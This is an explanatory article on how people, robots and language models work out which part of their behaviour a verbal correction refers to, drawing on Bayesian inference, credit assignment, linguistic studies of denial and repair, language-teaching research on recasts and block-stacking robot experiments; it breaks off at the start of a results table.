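# How agents work out which part of their behaviour a verbal correction refers to

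## What a verbal correction leaves open

In a verbal correction, a speaker tells an agent in ordinary language that something it did was wrong, with or without saying what would be right. The agent, which may be a person, a robot or a language model, has to work out which part of its behaviour the speaker meant to correct. That part is the target of the correction, and speakers often leave it unstated.

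Suppose an assistant at a small firm sends a client a 400-word apology for a late delivery and adds a discount on the next order. The manager reads the email and says, "That's too much." The complaint may concern the length of the email, the size of the discount or the tone, which the manager may find grovelling. Even if the assistant decides it was the discount, it is still unclear whether the manager objects to a discount of that size in this one email, for this client, or in every apology the firm sends. A correction's scope is the range of later situations to which the speaker means it to apply. If the manager meant the discount but the assistant starts writing shorter emails instead, the assistant has made a misattribution. The firm then keeps offering discounts that are too large, and its clients get emails that are curt for no reason.

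Chatbot users commonly give corrections that don't say what was wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, went through 223 usable conversations from a public collection and found 31 messages in which a user told the model that it was wrong. In 18 of these the user gave some information about the error or how to fix it, and in the other 13 the user gave none ("That's incorrect"). In another 37 messages the user only repeated or rephrased the original request, so the model had to infer that something had gone wrong. The sample is small and one author did most of the labelling, so the proportions are rough.

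### The separate unknowns

Most obviously, a verbal correction may not specify which object or words are at fault. In the email, it could mean the sentence offering the discount or all 400 words. For a robot clearing a table, it might mean one of several cups.

A verbal correction also leaves open when the mistake happened. The manager speaks after reading the finished email, but the assistant may have gone wrong much earlier, when it decided to offer compensation at all. With robots, the delay between fault and complaint can be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats the moment when a person steps in as evidence about what they object to. Using the timing helped to identify which features of a robot's motion prompt people to correct it and to infer the person's goal sooner, but it did not help the robot learn more precise constraints. *What Can One Sentence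 Fix?* (2026) asks whether feedback from an AI model could replace feedback from a person watching a robot. The person's advantage seemed to lie in judging how large the robot's miss was and when it happened, which the model did not do.

Once an agent knows which object and moment a correction refers to, it must still work out the feature, meaning which property of the object matters. "Too much", said of a discount, probably refers to its size, but it could refer to its expiry date or conditions. This is harder when a person corrects a robot by pushing its arm, because, as *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) points out, a single correction changes many features at once. The robot may also be tracking the wrong features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes feature sets that lack something relevant,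 include something irrelevant, or represent the right thing at the wrong level of abstraction, such as "laptop" when the person cares about electronics in general.

The fault can also lie in the agent's perception, its rules or its execution. The assistant may have misread a mild complaint as a furious one, followed a mistaken rule that every late delivery earns 20 per cent off, or typed 50 per cent when it meant to offer 5. The manager's words fit all three faults, but the remedies have little in common. *RoboThink* (2026) tested a robot that acts through a policy, the rule or model by which an agent chooses its next action or word. Rewording the instructions made this policy fail in about half of its episodes, even when the robot's motion was not drifting. Feedback about the motion corrected drift but did not help with the misunderstood instructions.

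Finally, a verbal correction leaves its scope open. A person who tells a robot not to spill coffee on a laptop probably wants it to keep drinks away from phones too, and probably does not want it to stop carrying drinks. Applying the correction outside its scope is overgeneralisation. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* describes it as still an open problem whether a robot's policy can retain what a correction expresses and apply it beyond the situation in which the person gave it.

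With three candidate targets, three levels and three scopes, the manager's three-word correction can be read in 27 ways. Many of these readings are far-fetched, and the assistant needs some way to tell which.

### Weighing the readings

Probability theory gives a standard way to do it. By Bayes' rule,

P(target | utterance, behaviour, context) ∝ P(utterance | target, behaviour, context) × P(target | behaviour, context).

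The last factor is the prior, the probability of each target before anyone spoke, given the situation and what the agent did. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that the speaker would have chosen these words if that were the target. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the probabilities.

The following numbers for the email are invented. The manager has complained about long emails before, so length gets a prior of 0.5, the discount 0.3 and the tone 0.2. But people who dislike an email's length tend to say "too long", whereas "too much" is natural for a sum of money. The likelihood of "too much" might then be 0.2 for length, 0.5 for the discount and 0.1 for the tone.

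| Target | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Discount | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Tone | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The wording outweighs the prior, so the discount is now the best guess about what the correction refers to. By these numbers, though, an assistant who acts on that guess will be wrong 44 per cent of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a bare score. If the manager had only marked the email 2 out of 10, and would have been about equally likely to give that mark for any of the faults, the likelihoods would cancel and the posterior would equal the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The assistant would learn that something was bad, but not which moment, feature, level or scope the mark referred to. "That's too much" is at least evidence for faults of excess over faults of omission, and for faults involving money over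 faults of manners.

Real systems rarely compute these products. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses nearly the same formula, but replaces the target with the set of features the person cares about. It then assumes a uniform prior and has a language model propose the most probable feature set directly. A uniform prior is convenient, but in the email example it would raise the discount from 0.56 to about 0.63, because the manager's known dislike of long emails would no longer count. A language model may still bring in such knowledge, but then nobody can tell how much weight that knowledge received.

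### Two older forms of the question

The problem has one root in the philosophy of language. In 1960 W. V. Quine imagined a linguist working without an interpreter among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could equally apply to a brief stage in a rabbit's existence or an undetached part of a rabbit. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a rabbit part. When a manager taps the screen and says "that", the tap is ambiguous in the same way, because it could refer to the length, the discount or the tone. Quine went much further and concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers would ever be disposed to say. The assistant faces a milder problem because the assistant and the manager share a language, and the assistant can ask.

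In AI research, grounding means linking words to the things, properties or actions they stand for. A robot that hears "not that one" must ground "that one" in a particular object before it can act on the correction.

The other root is a problem that Marvin Minsky described in 1961. A chess program makes a great many internal decisions during a game, then learns only whether it won or lost, and it has to divide the credit or blame among those decisions. Dividing it equally works only where the decisions are largely independent of one another, and Minsky thought that programs built that way could solve only weak problems. He cited an early program that tried to learn to write other programs by rewarding individual instructions whenever the program containing them succeeded. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Working out how much each part of a behaviour contributed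 to a result is now called credit assignment. Minsky agreed with Allen Newell, another pioneer of AI, that each game has to yield much more information than a win or a loss. A verbal correction is one way to supply that information.

The problem also arises in training language models. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its internal numbers, called weights. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and a reward for each attempt determines which choices become more probable. Each choice has an advantage, a number that sets how strongly to raise or lower that choice's probability. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines the advantage as the expected reward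 after making the choice minus the expected reward before making it.

Several widely used methods compute one advantage for the whole output and give it to every token. If the email scored 2 out of 10, this training would make the client's correctly spelled name less probable along with the discount. Such a signal is less useful for longer tasks. Zhang reports a software repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Under these methods, a single wrong step at the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

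### What words add to a score

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) work out how much better a learner could do with verbal feedback in an idealised task. The learner must find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, with S options at each step. They measure difficulty by the longest series of attempts in which each attempt could still reveal something new about the reward.

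When a task has L steps with S options each, and the only feedback is whether the entire chain is right, difficulty grows as S to the power L, because the learner may have to try every combination. If the feedback identifies the first wrong step, difficulty grows as S × L, because the learner can settle one step before moving to the next. If it also gives the right option for that step, difficulty grows as L, and a full demonstration makes it constant. With ten steps and four options each, the first three figures are roughly a million, 40 and 10, so most of the reduction comes from locating the error.

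The result assumes that the learner can check any candidate solution against the feedback and discard those that conflict with it. The learner can do this with "Step 3 is wrong", but "That's too much" rules out almost no candidates. The result therefore shows no benefit from words that the learner cannot connect to anything specific.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measures how well two models improve flawed answers when given differing amounts of help. The researchers made the flawed answers by planting a single error in good ones, for instance by swapping a cause with its effect or deleting a crucial detail.

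| Feedback given | Large model fixed the error | Small model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That a problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The large model found most of the errors without help, so verbal feedback could add little. For the small model, a bare "wrong" added about ten points, naming the problem another six, and giving the remedy a further fifteen. This order differs from the idealised result, where location accounted for most of the gain, plausibly because a weak model may detect a fault without being able to correct it. The planted errors were also matters of fact or logic, which a capable model can detect by rereading. An assistant cannot work out by rereading how large a discount a manager will tolerate, so the gap between the rows would probably be wider for targets of that kind.

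Evidence from real users is more mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, separated the polarity of feedback (good or bad) from its content. Using the content to improve a model helped on short questions written for a test, but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the automatic judging in such studies. In real conversations where a large model fixed the user's problem only with feedback, they found that an AI judge preferred the corrected answer in just 34 per cent of cases. This is a serious objection to any study that relies on such judges, but it does not show that every disappointing result had this cause.

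Words also vary in how clearly they identify the target. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a game. One player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, while the other, who alone could see what each shape was worth, sent advice by chat. The researchers split each message into a sentiment and the features it was about. Existing tools could extract the sentiment, but the features were harder to identify. In 63 per cent of rounds, the advice included plain evaluation such as "Not a good move", which applies to everything the learner had just picked up. In only 34 per cent did it include a description of what was valuable, such as a colour or a shape.

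### Where corrections enter an agent's life

If an agent applies a correction to the wrong part of its behaviour, the harm depends on how the correction is used. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use ordinary-language feedback to improve an agent, and sorts them by when the language takes effect and what it changes. Language can define the task before the agent acts, by setting out the goal, the available actions and what counts as success. It can guide the agent while it works, without changing the weights. It can also be used for training, which changes the weights and so affects all later behaviour. For example, a written bug report may set a coding agent's goal, error messages may prompt it to revise its attempt, and developers may later fine-tune it on records of its good and bad attempts.

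Within a task, a wrong guess usually does little damage. The assistant redrafts the email without the discount, the manager says "no, I meant the length", and they try again. However, accurate feedback doesn't prevent wrong guesses. Tayal and colleagues note that a model can receive a correct error report from a software tool and still misidentify the root cause of the error.

An agent with memory can apply a correction to later tasks without any training, by storing the lesson as text and retrieving it. The survey counts memory among the methods that work while the agent is running. If the manager wanted shorter emails but the stored note reads "never offer discounts", the agent repeats the error in every apology it writes until somebody finds the note and deletes it.

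The effects of training last longest, but training often discards the words of the correction. The survey arranges training methods by how far they compress the feedback. Some keep the full critique, a longer written assessment that may contain several corrections, and train the model to respond to it. Those at the other end keep only a preference between two outputs. Suppose the firm trains its email system on such a pair, with the 400-word apology as the worse example and a short, cool note without a discount as the better one. The two differ in length, discount and tone, and the data no longer include "That's too much", the only evidence that favoured one of these differences over the others.

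## How wording and conversation point to the target

If the manager had said "No, ten per cent" instead of "That's too much", the assistant would have had little to guess. A percentage can only replace the percentage in the email, so the complaint can't be about length or tone. Speakers often show what they are correcting without naming it, through their choice of words and when they speak in the conversation.

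### Denying part of a sentence

Appelgren and Lascarides (2020), in *Interactive Task Learning via Embodied Corrective Feedback*, give a simple example. One person says "Mary ate the last sandwich" and another replies "No, it was Tom." The second person disputes who ate the sandwich, but not that somebody ate it. The listener can find the rejected part by comparing the reply with the original sentence. "Tom" is a person's name and "Mary" is the only name it could replace, so the rest of the sentence is not in dispute.

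*A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) requires the same behaviour from a voice assistant that makes bank transfers. After "Transfer 50 euros to Robert", a user who says "No 40" wants to change the amount. If the system has heard "Robin", the user can say "No to Robert", and the system should change the recipient and keep the amount. This works because a transfer has one slot for a sum and one for a person. If the user had asked to send 50 euros to account 30, "No, 40" could refer to either number.

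Stress can settle some of these cases. English speakers tend to put the heaviest stress on the part of a sentence they are contrasting with an alternative, and linguists call that part the focus. A manager who says "I didn't ask you to email the CLIENT" implies that the assistant should have emailed somebody else, whereas "I didn't ask you to EMAIL the client" implies that a phone call would have been fine. The two sentences are identical in ordinary typing, so the writer has to add the alternative ("I asked you to phone") or leave the reader to guess. *The Semantics of Corrections* examines how corrections interact with contrastive focus, but only for speakers who correct themselves. Its analysis plausibly extends to people who correct others, such as managers and chatbot users, but this has not been established.

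A correction of an action is harder to interpret because there is no earlier sentence to compare it with. Appelgren and Lascarides study a simulated robot that builds towers of coloured blocks without knowing all the rules or any colour words. When the teacher says "No, that should be a blue block", the robot has to conclude that the block in question is not blue. By contrast, the instruction "Put a red block on a blue block" only makes sense if the scene contains a block of each colour. A robot that treated every sentence as a true description of the scene would misread the correction and learn the word "blue" from a block of some other colour.

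### Denying what nobody said outright

People can also object to what someone only hinted at or took for granted. Van der Sandt and Maier (2003), in *Denials in discourse*, treat a denial as an operation on the whole conversation so far, which withdraws information instead of only adding more. The withdrawn information may be a presupposition, something a sentence takes for granted. The assistant's apology "for the late delivery" presupposes that the delivery was late. If the manager says "We're not sorry for the late delivery, it came on the agreed day", an assistant who only makes the apology less grovelling has misunderstood what the manager is objecting to.

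A denial may also concern an implicature, something listeners infer from a speaker's choice of words. If the email says some of the firm's deliveries ran late, the client will infer that others were on time. The manager can object, "Not some, all of them", even though "some" was literally true.

Sometimes only the wording is at fault. In 1985 the linguist Laurence Horn discussed sentences such as "I didn't manage to trap two mongeese, I managed to trap two mongooses." The speaker did trap both animals and objects only to the plural. Horn called this metalinguistic negation, and *Metalinguistic negation and echoic use* reports that he glossed it as "I object to U", where U is an utterance. In the email, the manager might say "He isn't angry, he's disappointed", which could be a correction of fact or a request for a more tactful word.

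Linguists disagree about whether such examples show that "not" has two meanings. Seuren (1988), in *Presupposition and Negation*, argued that languages have two negation operators, a minimal one that preserves presuppositions and a radical one that does not. Others think there is only one "not" and that context determines how it is interpreted. Finding the target is much the same task on either view, since the two operators would sound alike in English. Listeners usually identify the target from the next clause. Without "I managed to trap two mongooses", most would conclude that the hunt had failed.

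A correction doesn't need a negative word. Linglib's *Denial in Discourse* lists "Mary IS happy" as a denial of "Mary is unhappy". *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* reports that developers of an Italian railway information line found something similar. When the system misheard callers and asked them to confirm the wrong thing, they very often skipped the "no" and repeated their request more loudly. Because the system had asked a yes-or-no question, the missing yes or no was a sign of trouble. Chatbot users who retype their request are doing much the same thing.

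### Third-position repair

The order of turns in a conversation also helps to identify the target. Conversation analysts use the word "repair" for how people deal with problems of speaking, hearing and understanding. In 1992 Emanuel Schegloff described a form he called third-position repair, which *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) sets out in steps. One person makes a request, and the other responds in a way that shows how they understood it. The first person sees the misunderstanding and corrects it. The other person can then respond again to the original request.

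*Why and When* (2023) includes a real example from a study in which a person played a search assistant in a chat. This person asked an awkwardly worded question, saw from the answer that the participants had misunderstood, and wrote "No, my question is: visas for people from what country?" The "no" means that the participants answered a different question, not that their answer was false.

A listener who recognises this pattern can therefore attribute the fault to their understanding of the request rather than to how well they carried it out. If the manager says "No, I meant the other client", the assistant can keep the apology and change the address. However, *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which people started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, using forms that were similar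 across the languages and largely independent of the kind of trouble that had prompted them. The form therefore makes it easy to notice that something went wrong, but the listener still has to work out the details from the words and the situation.

### How often learners find the target

Many language teachers favour the recast, in which the teacher repeats the learner's sentence with the error fixed but doesn't mention the error. For *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake*, Lyster and Ranta (1997) recorded 18.3 hours of lessons by four teachers in Canadian French immersion classes. The teachers responded to 62 per cent of the student turns that contained errors, and more than half of those responses were recasts.

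| Teacher's response to an error | Number | Student reacted to it | Student fixed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | 375 | 31% | 18% |
| Prompt for the correct form | 94 | 100% | 46% |
| Request for clarification | 73 | 88% | 27% |
| Comment or question about the error | 58 | 86% | 45% |
| Explicit correction | 50 | 50% | 36% |
| Repetition of the error | 36 | 78% | 31% |

One exchange shows why a student might miss a recast. A student left out a preposition in the French for "maple water", and the teacher repeated the phrase with the preposition, then said "C'est bien" ("That's good"). The student could reasonably have concluded that the original phrase was correct. These teachers also often repeated correct sentences to reinforce them, so a repetition alone was weak evidence of an error.

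The figures for recasts are low partly because students had little chance to respond. When they did not react to a correction, it was usually because the teacher had kept talking. The counts also cover only what students did next, and a student who stayed silent may still have understood the correction.

In *How Do Learners Perceive Interactional Feedback?* (Mackey, Gass and McDonough, 2000), ten learners of English and seven of Italian each spent 15 to 20 minutes with a fluent speaker, finding the differences between two similar pictures. The fluent speaker corrected errors wherever it seemed natural. Immediately afterwards, a second researcher played back a video of the session, paused it after each correction and asked what the learner had been thinking at the time. The learners commented on 192 corrections. The table gives the share of corrections for which the comment matched the kind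 of error.

| What the correction was about | Learners of English | Learners of Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 13% of 53 | 24% of 25 |
| Pronunciation | 60% of 47 | 21% of 14 |
| Vocabulary | 83% of 12 | 66% of 38 |

Across both groups, these rows cover 189 corrections. The learners' comments matched the kind of error in 79 and concerned a different kind in 78. In the other 32, the learner recalled nothing relevant or made a comment the researchers could not classify. One learner of Italian gave the word for "cups" the wrong ending and, when the interviewer queried it, wondered whether it was the right word for a cup. A learner of English who said "It have mixed colors" heard the corrected sentence and later recalled that "she just repeat what I said".

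Some of the 78 mismatches may not be misattributions. The researchers asked learners what they had been thinking, which is slightly different from asking what they took the correction to be about. One man had been thinking about how to describe a park, and the researchers recorded his comment as taking a grammar correction to be about meaning, but he may not have noticed the correction. The learners of English had to comment in English, which could also have limited what they reported. But the learners of Italian commented in their native English, and they also rarely mentioned grammar.

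It is also hard to tell whether learners had difficulty because the corrections concerned grammar or because they were recasts. In the English group, 49 of the 51 grammar corrections that the researchers sorted by format were recasts, whereas pronunciation corrections usually involved some back-and-forth. Mackey and colleagues suggest that grammar also fared badly because people in a conversation mainly want to understand each other, and a missing plural rarely gets in the way. In terms of Bayes' rule, learners who expect their partner to care about meaning start with a low prior probability that a correction is about grammar, and a recast gives them little reason to raise it.

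Learners sometimes fixed an error without reporting that they had noticed what was wrong. The English group changed what they had said after 58 corrections, but in 20 of those cases their comments did not match the target. A changed sentence is therefore imperfect evidence that the learner understood the correction.

### What makes a recast recognisable

Carpenter, Jeon and colleagues (2006), in *Learners' Interpretations of Recasts*, tested whether people need to hear an error to recognise its correction. They showed 34 advanced learners of English video clips of a teacher responding to other learners. Half of the viewers heard the learner's sentence first, while the other half watched clips from which it had been erased. Those who heard the sentence identified 33 per cent of recasts as corrections, compared with 20 per cent for those who did not. This fits a theory that the psychologist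 Matthew Saxton had proposed for young children, that placing the correct form next to the error reveals the fault.

Even so, both groups were more likely to label a recast as a plain repetition than as a correction. Facial expressions and gestures apparently didn't help much either. Fourteen of the viewers thought aloud as they watched. Only one of their 252 comments clearly relied on such a cue, and the viewer who made it reached a wrong answer.

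Among viewers who had heard the error, recognition was 58 per cent for pronunciation, 43 per cent for vocabulary and 19 per cent for grammar. The pronunciation recasts averaged three words and the grammar recasts ten. When a teacher replies "a crest" to a learner who said "a crust", the reply contains little besides the target, whereas a learner who hears a ten-word sentence with one added "s" has to find the difference. Because the grammar recasts were also longer, the effect of length cannot be separated from that of grammar in this study. The viewers were also judging corrections of other people's errors, which may be easier or harder than judging corrections of their own.

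Explicit correction does not always work. In the 1960s the psychologist David McNeill reported an exchange in which a child said "Nobody don't like me." The mother told the child to say "nobody likes me", and the child repeated the original sentence. After eight rounds of this, the mother asked the child to listen carefully, and the child said "Nobody don't likes me." The mother's sentence had no "don't" and had an "s" on the verb, but the child adopted only the "s". This is a single anecdote, and the child may have been too young to use the right construction even after noticing what was wrong with the old one.

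### The case for recasts

None of this proves that recasts fail to teach. Mackey, who had worked on both perception studies, later defended recasts in *The case against the case against recasts* (Goo and Mackey, 2013). Goo and Mackey counted more than 60 studies of interaction in second-language learning, many of which linked recasts to learning. They argued that the negative claims rested on a few studies with design problems, such as unequal chances to respond and failure to control for what learners already knew. Lyster and Ranta replied the same year, disputing the suggestion that researchers should stop comparing recasts with other kinds of correction.

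Carpenter and colleagues describe a study by Jennifer Leeman in which learners of Spanish improved when they heard correct forms made more noticeable, even without any sign that they had made an error. Unlike a bare "no", a recast supplies the correct sentence, so learners might absorb it without working out what they got wrong.

In classroom research by Rhonda Oliver and Mackey, children changed what they had said after 85 per cent of recasts when the class was explicitly discussing language, but after none when the teacher was managing the classroom. Children seem able to respond to recasts well enough when the activity makes language the likely target.

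### Repairs in a world of blocks

Machines also have to interpret third-position repairs. In *Repairs in a Block World*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024) had online workers tell a simulated robot which of ten unmarked blocks to move and where to put it. When the robot pointed at the wrong block or place, the worker corrected it. The 795 dialogues the researchers kept contain 629 corrections about the block and 635 about the destination. Many of the corrections are incomplete on their own. For example, "The right one!" identifies a block only to someone who knows where the robot was pointing.

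The researchers then had 22 people interpret the recorded dialogues in the robot's place. They chose the correct block 68 per cent of the time from the instruction and 75 per cent after a correction. The workers' unclear wording may explain some of the remaining errors. The researchers had programmed the original robot to choose correctly after any correction, however unclear, so the workers never found out when their wording had failed.

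The same dialogues were much harder for models that process both images and text. These were OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no training on the task, and two smaller open models, LLaVA and Idefics2, which the researchers fine-tuned.

| | Correct block from the instruction | Correct block after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 50% |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 16% | 60% |
| Idefics2, fine-tuned | 21% | 43% |

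All three models gained more from corrections than people did, though they had far more room to improve. Before fine-tuning, on a larger set of dialogues, the two small models had done worse on corrections than on instructions. Idefics2 scored 18 per cent on instructions and zero on corrections, possibly because it kept choosing the block that the robot had just pointed at by mistake. Random guessing would have scored 10 per cent.

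A model may score low on this test because it failed to make out the blocks, rather than because it misread the correction. Even on items where both human participants had chosen the right block, the models chose it only 35 to 45 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was better at judging the destination. After a correction, it missed the right spot by an average of 2.58 block-lengths, compared with 2.77 for the human participants.

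Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues also found that results depended on which tokens the models were trained to predict. Fine-tuning reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token. By default, the loss covered the whole dialogue, including the robot's wrong answer, so the model was trained to reproduce the mistake as well as the correction. When the researchers calculated the loss only on the final, correct answer, accuracy on corrected blocks rose from 26 to 47 per cent for Idefics2 and from 44 to 54 per cent for LLaVA. However, LLaVA became worse at choosing the destination.

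Training on the robot's wrong answer cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers removed only that answer from the loss and kept the user's words, Idefics2 improved slightly, to 32 per cent, but LLaVA fell to 37 per cent.

The models in this test are now far behind the best available. Newer models can usually act on a written correction that names the problem, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed using planted errors. Gemini-3-Flash did worst on errors where the researchers had swapped one name or thing for another, but it still dealt with 84.4 per cent of them.

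Visual reference remains harder. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), models had to pick out the pictures that a partner was describing. In one version of the game, GPT-5.5 scored 25.3 percentage points below people and Gemini-3.1-Pro 7.7 points below. GPT-5.5's gap widened to 41.1 points for tangrams, which are abstract figures with no obvious names. Models were allowed to change their selections but did so in at most 2 per cent of the 536 matches in any version. The study did not test how they respond when a user says "no", but if they so rarely reconsider a choice, users would have to do most of the correcting.

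## Using the situation to rule out readings

An agent can often interpret an ambiguous correction by ruling out readings that would make no sense as an objection to what it has just done. If the assistant's email had offered no discount, for example, "That's too much" could not have been a complaint about one.

Appelgren and Lascarides (2019) designed the simulated tower-building robot in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections* to work this way. They had warehouses in mind, where there are too many rules, and they change too often, for anyone to explain them all in advance, so supervisors find it easier to react to mistakes. In the fuller 2020 version, the agent has to stack ten blocks into one, two or three towers, and a simulated teacher corrects it whenever it breaks a rule it hasn't yet learned. The agent receives each block's colour as three numbers,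 for the amounts of red, green and blue light, and has to learn which combinations people call "red".

The teacher's typical correction is "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks". This could express either of two rules:

- **r1:** every red block must have a blue block directly beneath it.
- **r2:** every blue block must have a red block directly on top of it.

Under r1 a blue block can have anything on top of it, and under r2 a red block can sit on anything. In speech, stress might indicate which rule the speaker means, although Appelgren and Lascarides matched the stress patterns to the rules one way in 2019 and the opposite way in 2020.

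### When the correction makes sense

The agent assumes that the teacher is truthful and is talking about its latest action. A correction then makes sense only if that action broke a rule that the words could express, and that rule really is part of the goal. Appelgren and Lascarides call this coherence. With a for the action, u for the teacher's words, G for the rules in the goal and V(r, a) for "action a breaks rule r", the condition for this correction is

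Corr(a, u) ↔ (r1 ∈ G and V(r1, a)) or (r2 ∈ G and V(r2, a)).

If the agent thinks it has just put a yellow block on a green one, neither rule can explain the "no", so the agent can conclude that it has misjudged at least one colour.

An action can break a rule in two ways. The first is a direct violation, in which the two blocks the agent has just stacked already contradict the rule. For example, a red block on a yellow one directly violates r1, and a yellow block on a blue one violates r2.

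In an indirect violation, the tower doesn't break a rule yet, but the agent can no longer finish the task without removing the block it just placed. Suppose r1 is in the goal, and the agent puts a yellow block on the last available blue one while a red block is still on the table. No red block is out of place yet, but there is no blue block left to put the remaining red one on. More generally, the agent indirectly violates r1 if it covers a blue block with a non-red one and leaves more red blocks than blue ones on the table. It indirectly violates r2 if it puts a red block on a non-blue one and leaves too few red blocks to cover the remaining blue ones.

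A red block on a yellow one could therefore break r1 directly or r2 indirectly. The teacher shows which rule was broken by pointing at the tower if the violation is direct, and at a block that no longer has a permitted place if it is indirect.

| What the agent has just done | Teacher points at the tower | Teacher points at another block |
|---|---|---|
| Put a red block on a non-blue one | r1 | r2, and the other block is blue |
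| Put a non-red block on a blue one | r2 | r1, and the other block is red |

An agent can use this table to find the rule if it knows the colours, or the colours if it knows the rule. At the start it knows neither, so it has to work with probabilities.

### Working out the rule

Before any correction, the agent gives each rule a 0.1 probability of being in the goal. Suppose it has learned a little about colours and judges that the block it moved is red with probability 0.9 and the block below is blue with probability 0.2. The teacher points at the tower and says "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks".

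| Upper block | Lower block | Probability before the correction | Rule broken directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Not blue | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | r1 |
| Red | Blue | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Neither |
| Not red | Blue | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | r2 |
| Not red | Not blue | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Neither |

The correction rules out both rows marked "neither". The agent multiplies each of the other two by the probability that its rule is in the goal, which gives 0.072 for r1 and 0.002 for r2. Dividing each by their sum, 0.074, gives a probability of about 0.97 that the action broke r1 and 0.03 that it broke r2.

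The probability that a rule is in the goal is slightly higher, because a goal can contain a rule that this action did not break. For r1 it is 0.97 plus a tenth of the remaining 0.03, or about 0.98. For r2 it is 0.03 plus a tenth of 0.97, or about 0.12. The agent adopts any rule whose probability is above 0.5, so it adopts r1 but not r2.

If the agent knows nothing about the colours, each has a probability of 0.5 and the correction fits r1 and r2 equally well. Each rule then has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Both pass the threshold, although the correction is evidence that the agent broke only one of them. A lower prior would not prevent this, because with a prior of p each rule has a probability of (1 + p)/2, which is always above a half.

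If the agent adopted both rules, it would find no valid plan for many solvable problems, because together the rules require equal numbers of red and blue blocks. When it can't find a plan, the agent assumes that it has misjudged a colour, which would not be the real problem here. It then changes its colour judgements, trying the most likely combinations first, until a plan works. After 20 failed attempts, it ignores the rules and stacks the blocks in any order.

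To avoid this, the agent also checks whether it can tell which rule the action broke. If no rule reaches a probability of 0.7, it asks a yes/no question, such as "Is the block I just placed red?" A "yes" means that the action broke r1, since a direct violation of r2 needs an upper block that isn't red. The probability of r1 rises to 1, r2 falls back to 0.1, and the agent also learns that the lower block isn't blue. A "no" gives the reverse result, so r2 becomes certain and the agent learns that the lower block is blue.

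### Learning words from what they don't describe

Once the agent has some confidence in a rule, it can use the rule to infer a block's colour. Suppose it starts a new problem with a confidence of 0.98 in r1 and 0.12 in r2. It stacks two blocks in unfamiliar shades and receives the same correction, with the teacher pointing at the tower. The probability that the upper block is red rises from 0.5 to about 0.89. The agent stores colour examples when it is more than 70 per cent sure of them, so it adds the upper block's shade to its examples of "red". It judges later blocks by how close their shades are to the stored ones.

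The teacher is describing what should have happened, so the correction also shows that the lower block is not blue, which makes that block a negative example of "blue". The tower-building agent uses this fact to identify the rule but does not store it. Appelgren and Lascarides treated the shades outside a colour category as spread evenly over the spectrum and never updated that assumption, though they noted that corrections would make updating it easy.

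### Earlier corrections and silence

The teacher can also refer back to an earlier correction by saying "No, that is wrong for the same reason". The agent then knows that two actions broke the same rule, so evidence about any of the four blocks helps it interpret both corrections. This adds little when all four colours are unknown and each rule has a prior of 0.1, because the agent would already be 91 per cent sure that two identical corrections concerned the same rule, since it thinks a goal containing both possible rules is unlikely.

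The correction "No, that is not red either" can resolve an ambiguity in an earlier correction, because it makes sense only if the teacher has already objected to something that wasn't red. If the teacher earlier said "put red blocks on blue blocks" while pointing at the tower, that correction must have expressed r2, because a direct violation of r1 has a red block on top. The agent can therefore revise its interpretation of a correction several moves after receiving it.

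This teacher objects to every mistake, so silence is evidence too. If the agent puts a block that is certainly red on one that is certainly not blue and the teacher doesn't react, r1 can't be in the goal. With the less certain colours from the example above (0.9 and 0.2), silence would lower the probability of r1 from 0.55 to about 0.25. If the agent is sure of r2 and puts a block on a blue one without hearing a complaint, it knows that the block is red and can use it as an example of that colour.

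### How many mistakes the agent made

Appelgren and Lascarides compared three agents on 50 randomly generated goals of each kind. For each goal, a new agent that started with no colour words worked through 50 problems, each with ten blocks. The simplest agent avoided repeating a corrected move within a problem but carried nothing over to the next one. Another used the "no" and the pointing but ignored the rest of the sentence. The full agent used the pointing and the whole sentence. The table shows the average number of mistakes over the 50 problems.

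| Rules in the goal | No learning | "No" and pointing only | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
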